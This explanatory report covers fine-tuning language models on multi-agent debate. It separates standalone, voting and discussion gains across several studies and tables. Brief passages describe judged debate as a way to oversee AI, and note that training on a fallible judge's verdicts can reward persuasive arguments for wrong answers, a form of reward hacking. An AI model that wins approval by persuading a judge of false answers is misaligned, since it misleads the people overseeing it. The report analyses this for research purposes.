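# Fine-tuning language models on multi-agent debate: what the accuracy gains show about a model answering alone

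## Two kinds of debate, and three places an accuracy gain can come from

Multi-agent debate runs several copies of a language model on the same question to get a better answer. Each copy, or agent, writes an answer, then reads the others' answers and revises its own over one or more rounds. The group returns a single answer, usually by majority vote. This procedure involves no training. Several research groups have since trained the model on such debates, changing its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and report higher accuracy on tests of mathematics and question answering.

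Papers on fine-tuning with multi-agent debate often report the accuracy of a group that still debates during the test. That figure is of little use to someone who plans to run one copy of the trained model, once per question. Separating the group's accuracy from the single model's takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### How a multi-agent debate runs

The method comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers the question alone, writing out its reasoning. In the next round it receives the other agents' responses, with an instruction to treat them as additional information and give an updated answer. This can repeat for any number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, for two rounds. The conference version, published under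 the same title (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), adds that if the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer becomes the final one.

Suppose three agents are asked how many minutes a train takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. Agent A counts 20 minutes to ten o'clock, an hour to eleven and 15 minutes more, and gets 95. Agents B and C subtract 940 from 1115 as though clock times were ordinary numbers, and both get 175. A vote at this point would return the wrong answer, 175. In the second round, B and C may read A's working, correct their subtraction to use 60 minutes to the hour, and switch to 95. But A may instead switch to 175 because the other two agree on it. Whether the discussion helps depends on how often each outcome happens.

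In some of the debates Du and colleagues ran, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which no vote over the first answers could have done. In others, the agents settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Du and colleagues described the agents as rather "agreeable", and found that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. While discussing the computation needed to run so many copies, they also suggested that debates might serve as data to distil back into the original model. The discussion of training below starts from that suggestion.

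### Judged debate

In AI research, "debate" can also mean judged debate, in which two models argue before a judge, who decides which of them is right or whether an answer is correct, and the debaters' reward depends on the verdict. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) separates the two kinds of debate by purpose. Debate for oversight helps a judge assess an answer, while debate for answer generation improves the answer that the models produce together. A multi-agent debate can therefore succeed without an observer, while a judged debate fails if the judge believes the wrong side, even if the debaters' private answers were good.

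Researchers do not consistently distinguish the two terms. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. About 38% of the approaches they catalogued include a judge agent, which picks a winner or combines the arguments into a final answer. Such a judge is an alternative to a vote for ending the discussion. In this report, a debate counts as judged debate only when two models argue for the judge's verdict and that verdict sets their reward.

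### Fine-tuning, and who says which answer was good

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples. Three kinds of fine-tuning recur in work on debate.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses chosen by the trainer. It adjusts the model's weights to make each response more probable, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the examples are well-argued answers from debates, the model learns to write similar answers. The examples don't directly indicate which responses to avoid.

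Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds that information. Each training example is a pair of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For each response, r is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Training minimises −log σ(β(r_preferred − r_rejected)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β controls how far the model may move from where it began. Debates readily produce such pairs because some answers hold up under debate and others do not.

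In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses during training and a rule scores them. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. The model writes eight solutions to each mathematics problem, earning +1 for each correct final answer and −1 for each wrong one. Each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are right, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right solution scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training pushes the model towards solutions with positive scores and away from those with negative scores, and a rare success gets a bigger push than a common one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the problem drops out of training. When rewards come from checking final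 answers, as here, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

All three methods need a way to decide which responses count as good. This choice is separate from the choice of method and matters at least as much.

The simplest source is an answer key, a list of known correct answers to the training questions. It is reliable, but it exists only where somebody has already solved the problems. Grading against it also checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess with bad reasoning gets full marks.

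When there is no answer key, training can use a pseudo-label, which is the answer the models agree on, perhaps after a debate. This works to the extent that the agreed answers are correct, but debate can lead models to agree on wrong ones. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate among three copies of a model with a matched "reflection" condition, in which each copy reconsidered its answer the same number of times without seeing the others. Across three small open-weight models, debate raised the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. A trainer who keeps only unanimous answers to filter out mistakes would therefore let more mistakes through after a debate than after separate reflection.

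The last source is a judge, either a person or another model, who reads the arguments and gives a verdict. A judge can rule on questions that have no answer key, and the verdict, unlike a pseudo-label, comes from outside the group of debaters. But a judge can be wrong, so training on its verdicts can reward persuasive arguments for wrong answers. The reward may then rise without the answers improving, which is a form of reward hacking.

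### Splitting a gain into three parts

Standalone accuracy, S, is the share of questions one model gets right when it sees only the question and answers once. Vote accuracy, V, is the share a majority vote over several independent answers from that model gets right. Team accuracy, T, is the share the group gets right after discussion, where the group's answer is either a vote or one designated agent's last answer. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark accuracy before and after training.

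Many headline figures amount to a comparison between the trained team and the untrained single model, T₁ − S₀. That difference splits exactly:

T₁ − S₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (V₁ − S₁) + (T₁ − V₁)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the identity holds whatever the numbers are. Only the first bracket measures the change in one copy's accuracy when it answers alone. The second is what voting adds to the trained model's accuracy. The third is what discussion adds to the vote, and it can be negative. In a made-up case where S₀ is 60%, S₁ is 62%, V₁ is 70% and T₁ is 73%, the headline improvement is 13 points, but someone who deploys a single copy gets only 2 of those points.

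The last two brackets exist without any training, and published results on untrained models show how much they can vary. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, Du and colleagues measured 77% for a single agent, 81% for a vote and 85% for debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on questions from the same set. One copy alone scored 76.4%, a vote scored 87.6%, and the group after debate scored 84.2%.

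| Untrained model, GSM8K | S | V | T | V − S | T − V | T − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (Du and colleagues) | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Wynn and colleagues) | 76.4 | 87.6 | 84.2 | +11.2 | −3.4 | +7.8 |

In both cases the debating team scored about eight points higher than the single agent, but that comparison alone doesn't show how much discussion contributed. For Llama, the vote produced all of the gain and discussion then reduced it. For GPT-3.5, discussion added 4.0 points to the vote's score, but that gain is uncertain because the figures come from only a hundred problems, with error margins of nearly four points on both the vote and the debate. The gain credited to discussion also depends heavily on the vote baseline. In the 2023 preprint, the vote scored 69% on arithmetic and debate scored 81.8%, a difference of 12.8 points. In the 2024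 version, the same vote scored 75%, which left 6.8 points for discussion.

The split depends on how many answers go into the vote that gives V. Three agents who answer once and revise twice write nine responses, so a vote over their three first answers uses only a third of the computation, and T − V then mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of more computation. A budget-matched comparison uses nine samples for the vote. Some groups instead report T₁ − T₀, the debating team's accuracy after training minus its accuracy before. This is fairer than T₁ − S₀ because both sides include voting and discussion, but it does not measure S₁, since the agents may have become better at reading one another's work without becoming better at solving problems alone. Even a solid gain from S₀ to S₁ need not be due to debate, because ordinary training on the same questions with the same answer key might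 have produced the same gain. The only way to find out is to train a second model that way.

### Why voting helps without any discussion

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, nearly five percentage points higher than a single agent, without any training or communication. With five agents, the probability rises to 0.683. Majority voting lowers accuracy when each agent is right less than half the time. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority of three is right with probability 0.352.

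Real samples from one model do not behave like independent voters across a whole test, because they share the model's strengths and weaknesses. A model with an average accuracy of 0.6 might have a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 0.3 chance on the other half. A majority vote among three samples raises accuracy to 0.972 on the easy half but lowers it to 0.216 on the hard half. Overall accuracy is then 0.594, slightly below the 0.6 from a single sample.

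Bay and Yearick (2026) analyse the general case in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Samples for a fixed question are nearly independent, but as their number grows, the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. In logs of 10,000 attempts per question on GSM8K, another small Llama model, Llama-3-8B, got 77% right on a single attempt and levelled off at 87% with voting. At least one attempt was correct for almost every question, so for about an eighth of the questions the model could produce the right answer but gave a wrong one more often.

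Voting works better on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no questions, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A correct answer that appears 30% of the time still wins if no single wrong answer appears more often. On 500 competition-level problems, a much smaller model scored about 27% on a single attempt and 45% by vote. Bay and Yearick calculate that more than half of the problems it got right by vote were ones it got right on less than half of its individual attempts.

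The plateau also suggests one way fine-tuning could raise standalone accuracy without teaching the model any new mathematics. If training makes a model give its most common answer to each question nearly every time, S₁ rises towards the old vote accuracy. Voting then adds little, because the copies already agree. The team's score could stay the same while the single model improves a lot, so a change in the team's score can understate the standalone gain as well as exaggerate it.

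Debate adds another source of dependence between agents, because they can copy answers they have read. Batra and colleagues used the correlation between agents' successes and failures to estimate how many independent voters a group is worth. On questions where the three agents had disagreed at first, the group was worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of separate reflection. After that much debate, the final vote adds little, so any advantage over the initial vote has to come from agents switching to correct answers during the debate. In the three-round runs, groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83% of cases.

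### Four views of the gains

The reported gains can be interpreted in four ways, some of which are compatible. One is that the models have learned to propose, criticise and revise together, and that a model taken out of the group loses most of the benefit. That loss doesn't matter to a user who can run the whole group.

Another view is that training can give a single model the gain from debate. Debate exposes errors and produces better answers than the model would give without debate, so training on the result should let the model reach those answers alone. Liu and colleagues report that a single model trained on its own disagreements improves both when it answers alone and when it debates.

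Sceptics think most of the gain comes from voting and ordinary training. They can point to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), where debate's advantage over a single agent disappeared once the single agent's answer was chosen by a vote over nine samples. If they are right, a trainer with an answer key could skip the debates and lose little accuracy.

The remaining view comes from safety research, where the size of a gain matters less than whether it persists without an answer key. Where a key exists, people can already check the final answer and train on it directly. The hard cases are questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check. In those cases, a judge weaker than the debaters has to supply the reward, and after training the model may have to answer with no opponent to point out its mistakes.

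## Multiagent finetuning: separate generators and critics trained on their own debates

*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) trains a team of models with different weights and different jobs. The method copies one base model several times, has the copies debate, and fine-tunes each copy on its own contributions to the debates. Some copies become generators, which propose first answers, and the others become critics, which read those answers and write revised ones. The method needs training questions but no answer key.

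Multiagent finetuning was meant to get past a limit on self-improvement, in which a model trains on text it has written itself. Self-improvement avoids the cost of buying training examples from a stronger model, whose terms of use often forbid this anyway. But the gains usually run out after two or three rounds of training. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute this to the model imitating its own output, which narrows its range of responses.

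### One iteration of training

The main experiments use three generators, three critics and two rounds of debate. All six agents start as the same model, so the first debate is an ordinary multi-agent debate. Each generator answers the question alone. Each critic then receives a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a new answer. The critics' majority final answer becomes the pseudo-label, ŷ.

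The debates on all the training questions then yield six training sets. Generator 1's set contains its own first-round answers that match ŷ, and nothing written by generators 2 or 3. A critic's set contains whole sequences of answers, from the first round to the last, in which the last answer matches ŷ. These sequences come in two kinds. In the corrected ones, D⁻, the first answer differed from ŷ and the last one agreed with it. In the maintained ones, D⁺, the answer matched ŷ at both ends. The critic trains on a mixture:

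D = wD⁻ + (1 − w)D⁺

Here w is the proportion of examples drawn from the corrected set. Suppose a critic has 300 maintained sequences and 60 corrected ones. Without weighting, only one example in six would show an answer changing, and the critic might learn mostly to leave answers alone. If w is 0.5, half the examples are corrections.

Supervised fine-tuning on these sets produces three different generators and three different critics. They debate the same questions again, and their answers supply the data for the next iteration. At test time all six models debate, and a vote among the critics' last answers gives the result. Despite their name, the critics produce new answers to the question and don't have to write criticism.

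In the train-timetable example from the previous section, agent A answered 95 minutes, which is right, and agents B and C answered 175. If B and C change their answers to 95 during the debate, generator A trains on its correct working, and the other two generators get no example from this question. Critics B and C each train on a sequence that moves from the wrong answer to the right one, and critic A trains on a sequence that stays right throughout.

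But if A switches to the majority's answer, ŷ is 175, and generators B and C train on the faulty subtraction. Critic A's sequence goes from the right answer to the wrong one, but it is added to D⁻ as a correction. The procedure can't distinguish a real correction from an agent adopting the majority's wrong answer, and raising w gives both more weight.

### Why each model trains only on its own answers

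Separate training sets are meant to keep the three generators from making the same mistakes. If all three trained on a shared pool of approved solutions, their mistakes would probably overlap more with each iteration, and the critics would have fewer different answers to compare.

The *Multiagent Finetuning* project page (2025) includes a sample debate about the greatest common divisor of 315 and 108. One model might factorise the numbers as 3² × 5 × 7 and 2² × 3³ and take the shared part, 3² = 9. Another might divide repeatedly. Dividing 315 by 108 leaves 99, dividing 108 by 99 leaves 9, and 9 divides 99 exactly. If each model trains only on its own successful working, the first gets more practice at factorising and the second at repeated division.

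The copies start out identical, so in the first iteration random sampling determines which copy factorises and which one divides. Any specialisation has to develop from accidental differences between a few hundred examples. Subramaniam and colleagues still found that the team's responses stayed more varied over successive iterations than those of a single model trained repeatedly on its own output. This supports the first part of their argument, but showing that the variety makes the team more accurate would require comparing a varied team with a uniform one that had the same training.

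Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) later ran nearly that comparison in *MADA-RL*. They trained three generators and three critics by reinforcement learning, giving each generator a different set of 7,500 mathematics problems and dividing the critics' data in the same way. The team of six distinct models averaged 41.9% over five mathematics benchmarks. With three copies of one generator and three of one critic, the average was 41.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Diversity may still help a little, or help more after several iterations, but it can't account for much of the team's advantage over a single model.

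### What the team scored

Subramaniam and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 and three smaller open-weight models, Phi-3, Mistral and LLaMA-3. The tasks were arithmetic on generated expressions, GSM8K (which they call GSM), and the three easiest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. For each task they drew 500 questions for training and another 500 for testing.

With 500 test questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, which matches the errors reported on MATH. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about three points if their errors are independent, so differences of one or two points in these results mean very little.

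After one iteration of finetuning, the team beat every baseline on every task. Three of the five baselines used no finetuning: a single model, a vote among three copies, and a debate. The other two were STaR, an earlier self-improvement method that uses an answer key, and a model finetuned on answers that had won a vote, with another vote at test time.

In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a model writes a step-by-step solution to each training question, and the solutions that reach the known answer become training data. Where the model fails, it tries again with the correct answer as a hint. If the new solution reaches that answer, it joins the training data with the hint removed. Each round trains the original model on all the collected solutions, and the newly trained model writes the next set, until accuracy stops rising. After this training, GPT-J, a model of six billion parameters,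 scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

Unlike Subramaniam and colleagues, Zelikman and colleagues attribute the plateau in self-improvement to training a model only on its successes. The model learns nothing from the problems it fails, so it stops improving when it stops solving new problems. They use hints to bring the failed problems back into training.

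Subramaniam and colleagues stress that their team of models beat STaR without using an answer key. But the two methods also answered the test in different ways. As they describe the baseline, the finished STaR model answers alone, while the team writes six answers and votes on the last three. The result therefore doesn't show that debates make better training data than an answer key does.

On MATH, the base Phi-3 model scored 45.6%, and the trained team scored 58.8% after one iteration, a gain of 13.2 points. The best baseline, a simpler method, reached 53.4%, a gain of 7.8 points, so the full procedure added 5.4 points beyond it.

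Nearly half of the first pseudo-labels were probably wrong. They came from the same kind of untrained debate that served as a baseline, and that baseline's majority answer was right on at most 53.4% of the test questions. The training questions were drawn at random from the same source as the test questions, so accuracy on them was probably similar. For Mistral, whose best baseline on MATH reached only 18.9%, probably around four in five labels were wrong.

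The training sets would have contained a smaller share of errors than that, because when agents scatter over several wrong answers, few first-round answers match whichever one wins. Even so, the accuracy of the team of Mistral agents rose to 22.5% after one iteration. The model seems unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from labels of this quality. Training may instead have made it more consistent in using methods it already had, or better at setting out an answer and revising it.

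Between the first and fifth iterations, the Phi-3 team's accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% to 66.0%, and the Mistral team's rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. Phi-3's total gain over the single model before finetuning was 20.4 points. When Subramaniam and colleagues instead trained one model repeatedly on the answers that its debates had approved, accuracy levelled off after the first iteration and then fell. They suspect the model overfitted to a small range of responses. This comparison is the best evidence for their design, because the team kept improving after the single model had stopped. But these gains are in team accuracy, so they don't show whether any member got better at answering alone.

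Another group later ran the method on newer models, as a baseline for a different technique. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* keeps the same design of 500 training questions, 500 test questions, three agents and two rounds. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) reports these scores on MATH:

| Base model | Untrained, single answer | Trained team | Difference |
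|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.8 | 71.2 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.6 | 75.8 | +32.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 63.8 | 60.2 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.2 | 39.7 | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42.6 | 72.4 | +29.8 |

Three of the five gains are much larger than any gain in the original MATH results after one iteration, and one model got slightly worse. There is no score for an untrained debate or a vote, so the comparison can't show what the training contributed.

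The low starting scores may also understate the model's ability. The new technique in that work leaves the language model's own weights unchanged and trains only small add-on modules, through which the agents share internal representations as well as text. With it, Qwen3-1.7B reached 93.0%. A single answer scored 43.6%, but the model could evidently already solve far more of these problems than that. Some of the trained team's 32-point gain may likewise have come from drawing out existing ability.

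In that work, the accuracy of a trained team of two Llama-3-8B agents on MATH fell as the number of debate rounds went from two to six, while agreement rose slightly. Pulici and colleagues, however, found that a third round raised accuracy by 1.4 points in their own team of agents.

### How much a lone trained model gained

Subramaniam and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered. In one of these ablations, a single fine-tuned model answers the test questions without debate, which comes close to measuring standalone accuracy.

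On MATH, GPT-3.5 scored 46.8% before fine-tuning, the single fine-tuned model scored 48.9%, and the full trained team scored 60.6%. The single model therefore gained 2.1 points, compared with 13.8 for the team. The 2.1-point gain is smaller than the standard error of the difference, so the true gain could be zero.

Other combinations of model and task came out differently:

| Model and task | Untrained model | Fine-tuned model, no debate | Change |
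|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 46.8 | 48.9 | +2.1 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM | 75.6 | 75.0 | −0.6 |
| LLaMA-3, GSM | 75.0 | 81.6 | +6.6 |
| Mistral, GSM | 35.6 | 51.2 | +15.6 |

Mistral's gain of 15.6 points on GSM is far beyond sampling error, and LLaMA-3's gain of 6.6 points is more than twice its standard error. Training on debates can therefore improve a model that answers alone. GPT-3.5 had no measurable improvement on the same task, though it could have learned from its debates too. Mistral, the weaker model, perhaps had more to gain from giving its most common answer more consistently. LLaMA-3 doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since it began almost level with GPT-3.5 and still improved.

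The lone model in the ablation came from the single-agent variant, not from the team's generators. In that variant, one model trains on the responses that match the debate's majority answer. A specialised generator trains only on its own matching responses, a smaller and perhaps more uniform set. It might answer better alone than the single-agent model because its examples are more consistent in style, or worse because it has fewer of them. The 48.9% result therefore doesn't show how well a specialised generator would answer alone.

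For the same reason, the three-part split of a gain doesn't apply directly. S₁ must be the standalone accuracy of a model in the trained team, but here it is the accuracy of a different model. The 11.7-point difference between 48.9 and 60.6 combines the effects of debate, voting, critics and separate training sets.

The appendices of *Multiagent Finetuning* also don't give the score of a specialised generator answering by itself. They cover teams of five agents, changes to the sampling temperature, a cooperative alternative to debate, all the difficulty levels of MATH, and MMLU, a broader test of knowledge.

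### Generators tested alone

Pulici and colleagues did test their generators alone. Their system also divides the work between generators and critics, but its training differs in ways that matter for the comparison. They used reinforcement learning with an answer key, whereas Subramaniam and colleagues used imitation with pseudo-labels. They trained the generators separately, without debate, and only the critics saw other models' answers. Their base model was small, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and they trained only LoRA adapters, which are compact sets of weights added to the model.

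The critics' reward encourages them to be right when the generators are wrong. An answer earns 2 points for being correct, plus a bonus or penalty of up to half a point for length. Training then subtracts twice the generators' average accuracy on that question. Leaving length aside, the critic's score is

A = 2(c − g)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and g is the share of generators that were right. If one of three generators was right, a correct critic scores +1.33 and a wrong one −0.67. If no generator was right, a correct critic scores +2 and a wrong one loses nothing. If all three were right, a correct critic gains nothing, while a wrong one, having spoiled a good answer, scores −2.

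Team accuracy here is the average accuracy of the three critics' last answers, with no final vote. The table compares it with single-answer accuracy, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The table also includes two models made with other groups' methods and not trained for debate. DeepScaleR is a full fine-tune on a much larger dataset. Pulici and colleagues made STILL-3-LoRA by retraining another such model with LoRA adapters.

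| Model | Alone | In a team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 36.1 | 39.9 | +3.8 |
| MADA-RL | 36.7 | 41.9 | +5.2 |
| STILL-3-LoRA | 36.3 | 41.3 | +5.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 39.3 | 44.3 | +5.0 |

The MADA-RL generators scored only 0.6 points higher than the untrained model when answering alone, with a standard error of 0.3 on each score. The trained team scored 5.8 points higher than the untrained single model. Debate among untrained copies accounts for 3.8 of those points, the generators' own improvement for 0.6, and the trained team's extra gain from its second round for the remaining 1.4.

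Pulici and colleagues interpret the 5.2-point drop without debate, the largest of any model they tested, as a sign that training had specialised the roles and not just improved individual reasoning. But STILL-3-LoRA and DeepScaleR, neither of which had trained as a generator or critic, each lost 5.0 points when they answered alone, which weakens that interpretation. The trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for untrained copies in the same role, a small but real increase that the reward was meant to produce.

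This is still the clearest case of a gain limited mostly to the team. The team improved by 2.0 points over an untrained team (p < 0.001), while its generators barely improved when answering alone. This result can't substitute for the missing figure for *Multiagent Finetuning*, because generators that imitate debate winners may develop differently from generators trained separately against an answer key. DeepScaleR's score of 39.3% when answering alone also shows that the base model could have gained more standalone accuracy with more data and training of all its weights.

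### The price of keeping the team

A team with three generators and three critics has six sets of trained weights. For each question, it generates six answers, plus summaries between rounds. Subramaniam and colleagues acknowledge that this takes much more computation than fine-tuning and running one model. Pulici and colleagues use adapters to reduce the computation needed for training, but their team of models still generates almost 34,000 tokens per question, which they estimate is roughly ten times a single model's output.

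Arize's *Multiagent Finetuning*, which summarizes a talk with the method's co-inventor Yilun Du, lists a trade-off between improving individual agents and improving how well the whole system cooperates. It also mentions a possible single-model version, in which the model would be prompted to reason in several ways.

Subramaniam and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the computation needed to answer: distilling the debate into one model that can give the team's answer on its own. Their single-agent variant was already a crude attempt at this, since it trained one model on responses selected through debate. A fuller attempt could also use what that variant leaves out, such as the wrong answers and the reasons agents gave for abandoning them.

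## Actor-critic debate training: one model answers, another learns to criticise

*ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trains two language models, an actor that answers the question and a critic that only comments on the actor's answers. In multiagent finetuning, by contrast, the critics also answer the question. The actor and critic still exchange messages at test time, and the actor's last answer counts as the pair's final answer.

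The terms "actor" and "critic" come from reinforcement learning, where they have different meanings. The actor is the policy, which chooses what to do, and the critic is a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current position. *AffectAgent* (2026), a system of language-model agents for recognising emotions, has a critic of this kind, which its developers use to steady training and then discard. The critic in ACC-Collab is instead a second language model, kept after training, that writes its comments in ordinary English.

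### The exchange, and training one side at a time

A discussion has five rounds, numbered 0 to 4. In round 0 the actor answers the question with no other input, and the critic reads the question and the answer and writes a comment. In each later round the actor sees the question, its own previous answer and the critic's comment, and answers again. There is no vote. The actor writes five answers and reads four comments in total, so producing one final answer takes at least nine responses.

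The aim is to train both models so that the actor's final answer is correct as often as possible. This is hard to optimise directly because each response depends on the other model's previous one, back to round 0. Estornell and colleagues therefore train one model at a time. They first hold the actor fixed and train the critic to write comments that lead this actor to correct answers, then hold the new critic fixed and train the actor to respond to it. They liken this to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other picks the best reply. One cycle usually produced a good pair. They call the version with two cycles ACC-Collab+.

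### Scoring a comment by what happens after it

An answer key can grade an answer but not a comment. ACC-Collab grades both by their effect on the rest of the discussion. For a question x with correct answer y, the partial-trajectory reward of a response z is

r(z, x, y) = the probability that the actor's final answer is y, given that the discussion has just reached z

In practice, Estornell and colleagues estimate r by simulating one further round several times from z and taking the share of correct answers. This shortcut undervalues a comment that would help only two rounds later. Estimates from simulation are also noisy, and *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* recommends a critic in the reinforcement-learning sense to address this. The closest equivalent in ACC-Collab is r.

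Preference training needs a better and a worse response at the same point in the discussion. To get them, ACC-Collab has the model write two extra, guided responses. The prompt for one contains the correct answer and asks the model to support it, while the prompt for the other contains a wrong answer. In slides for a conference talk on *ACC-Collab*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues call these responses "hinted" and "anti-hinted". Sampling many responses and keeping the best and worst is an alternative, but it takes a lot of compute, and a weak model may produce no good responses to a hard question. STaR also used hints, but ACC-Collab keeps a hinted response only if it changes the likely outcome of the discussion.

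Write z for the natural response, z₊ for the hinted one and z₋ for the anti-hinted one. Two differences decide what happens to them:

Δ₊ = r(z₊) − r(z)

Δ₋ = r(z) − r(z₋)

If Δ₊ is at least a threshold ε, the hinted response becomes the preferred response in a training pair and the natural response becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, if Δ₋ is at least ε, the natural response is preferred and the anti-hinted response is rejected. If both differences are below ε, the example is discarded.

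In an invented example, a passage says that a museum opens every day except Mondays and public holidays, and the actor is asked whether it opens every Sunday. The answer is no, since a public holiday can fall on a Sunday, but the actor answers yes. The critic's natural comment agrees with the actor. Two of ten simulated continuations then reach the correct answer, so r(z) is 0.2. A hinted comment points out the clause about public holidays, and seven of ten continuations are correct. With an anti-hinted comment, one of ten is correct. Δ₊ is 0.5, which is above the ε of 0.3, so the pair goes into the critic's training set with the hinted comment preferred.

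Suppose the actor's first answer was correct. Nine of ten continuations stay correct after the natural comment, ten after the hinted one and seven after the anti-hinted one. The differences are 0.1 and 0.2, so the example is discarded. If only four had stayed correct after the anti-hinted comment, Δ₋ would have been 0.5, and the critic would have learned to prefer its natural comment to the misleading one.

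With only ten simulations per comment, the estimated difference between two comments that both have a true value of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.22. Some pairs would therefore exceed a threshold of 0.3 by chance.

The models then train on the pairs with DPO. The training prompt contains the question and the previous round's responses but not the hint, so each model learns to give, without the hint, the response it first wrote when shown the answer. DPO alone only widens the gap between the two responses, so the preferred one's probability can fall as long as the other's falls faster. Estornell and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards the model for raising the preferred response's probability. They took this combined objective from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024).

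For the critic this is a new kind of training signal. For the actor it is less new than it looks. A hinted answer will usually just be the correct answer, and an actor that has just given the correct answer will probably give it again in the next round. So most of the actor's pairs probably amount to a right answer preferred to a wrong one, which is what anybody with an answer key could construct without a critic. The training objective also includes round 0, where the actor has only the question, and the published prompts include a guided version for answering without debate. (The pseudocode starts its guided responses one round later, so it isn't clear how much of the data came from round 0.)

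### Results on five benchmarks

Estornell and colleagues tested three open-weight models: Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). The benchmarks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), BBH (a mixture of hard reasoning tasks), SCIQ (school science) and ARC (multiple-choice reasoning questions, not the visual puzzles of the same name). Every score below is a percentage after five rounds of discussion, including the SFT scores, since those models also debated. The two middle columns give scores for one trained model paired with an untrained partner.

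| Model and benchmark | Untrained debate | SFT | Trained actor only | Trained critic only | ACC-Collab | ACC-Collab+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, BoolQ | 81.1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 83.4 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3, MMLU | 63.5 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3, BBH | 51.4 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 55.0 | 59.3 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3, SCIQ | 92.3 | 92.5 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 94.8 |
| Llama-3, ARC | 87.4 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
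| Mistral, BoolQ | 79.8 | 84.0 | 87.3 | 84.3 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 56.2 | 59.4 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 67.2 |
| Mistral, BBH | 46.2 | 43.9 | 49.3 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| Mistral, SCIQ | 85.6 | 85.8 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| Mistral, ARC | 82.3 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| Gemma-2, BoolQ | 75.9 | 78.3 | 83.9 | 77.4 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| Gemma-2, MMLU | 57.8 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 55.5 |
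| Gemma-2, BBH | 44.9 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 47.5 | 51.3 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2, SCIQ | 90.3 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| Gemma-2, ARC | 84.3 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

One cycle of training beat untrained debate in fourteen of the fifteen combinations, by 3.7 points on average. Accuracy on BoolQ improved most consistently, by about eight points for each model. On ARC, where all three models already scored above 80%, the gains were two points or less.

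The exception is Gemma-2's large drop on MMLU, from 57.8% to 51.0%. A second training cycle recovered only part of that loss. The second cycle helped Mistral on every benchmark, including by 8.2 points on BBH, but it lowered the scores of both other models on BBH, SCIQ and ARC. Estornell and colleagues advise setting some questions aside to check whether further training does harm.

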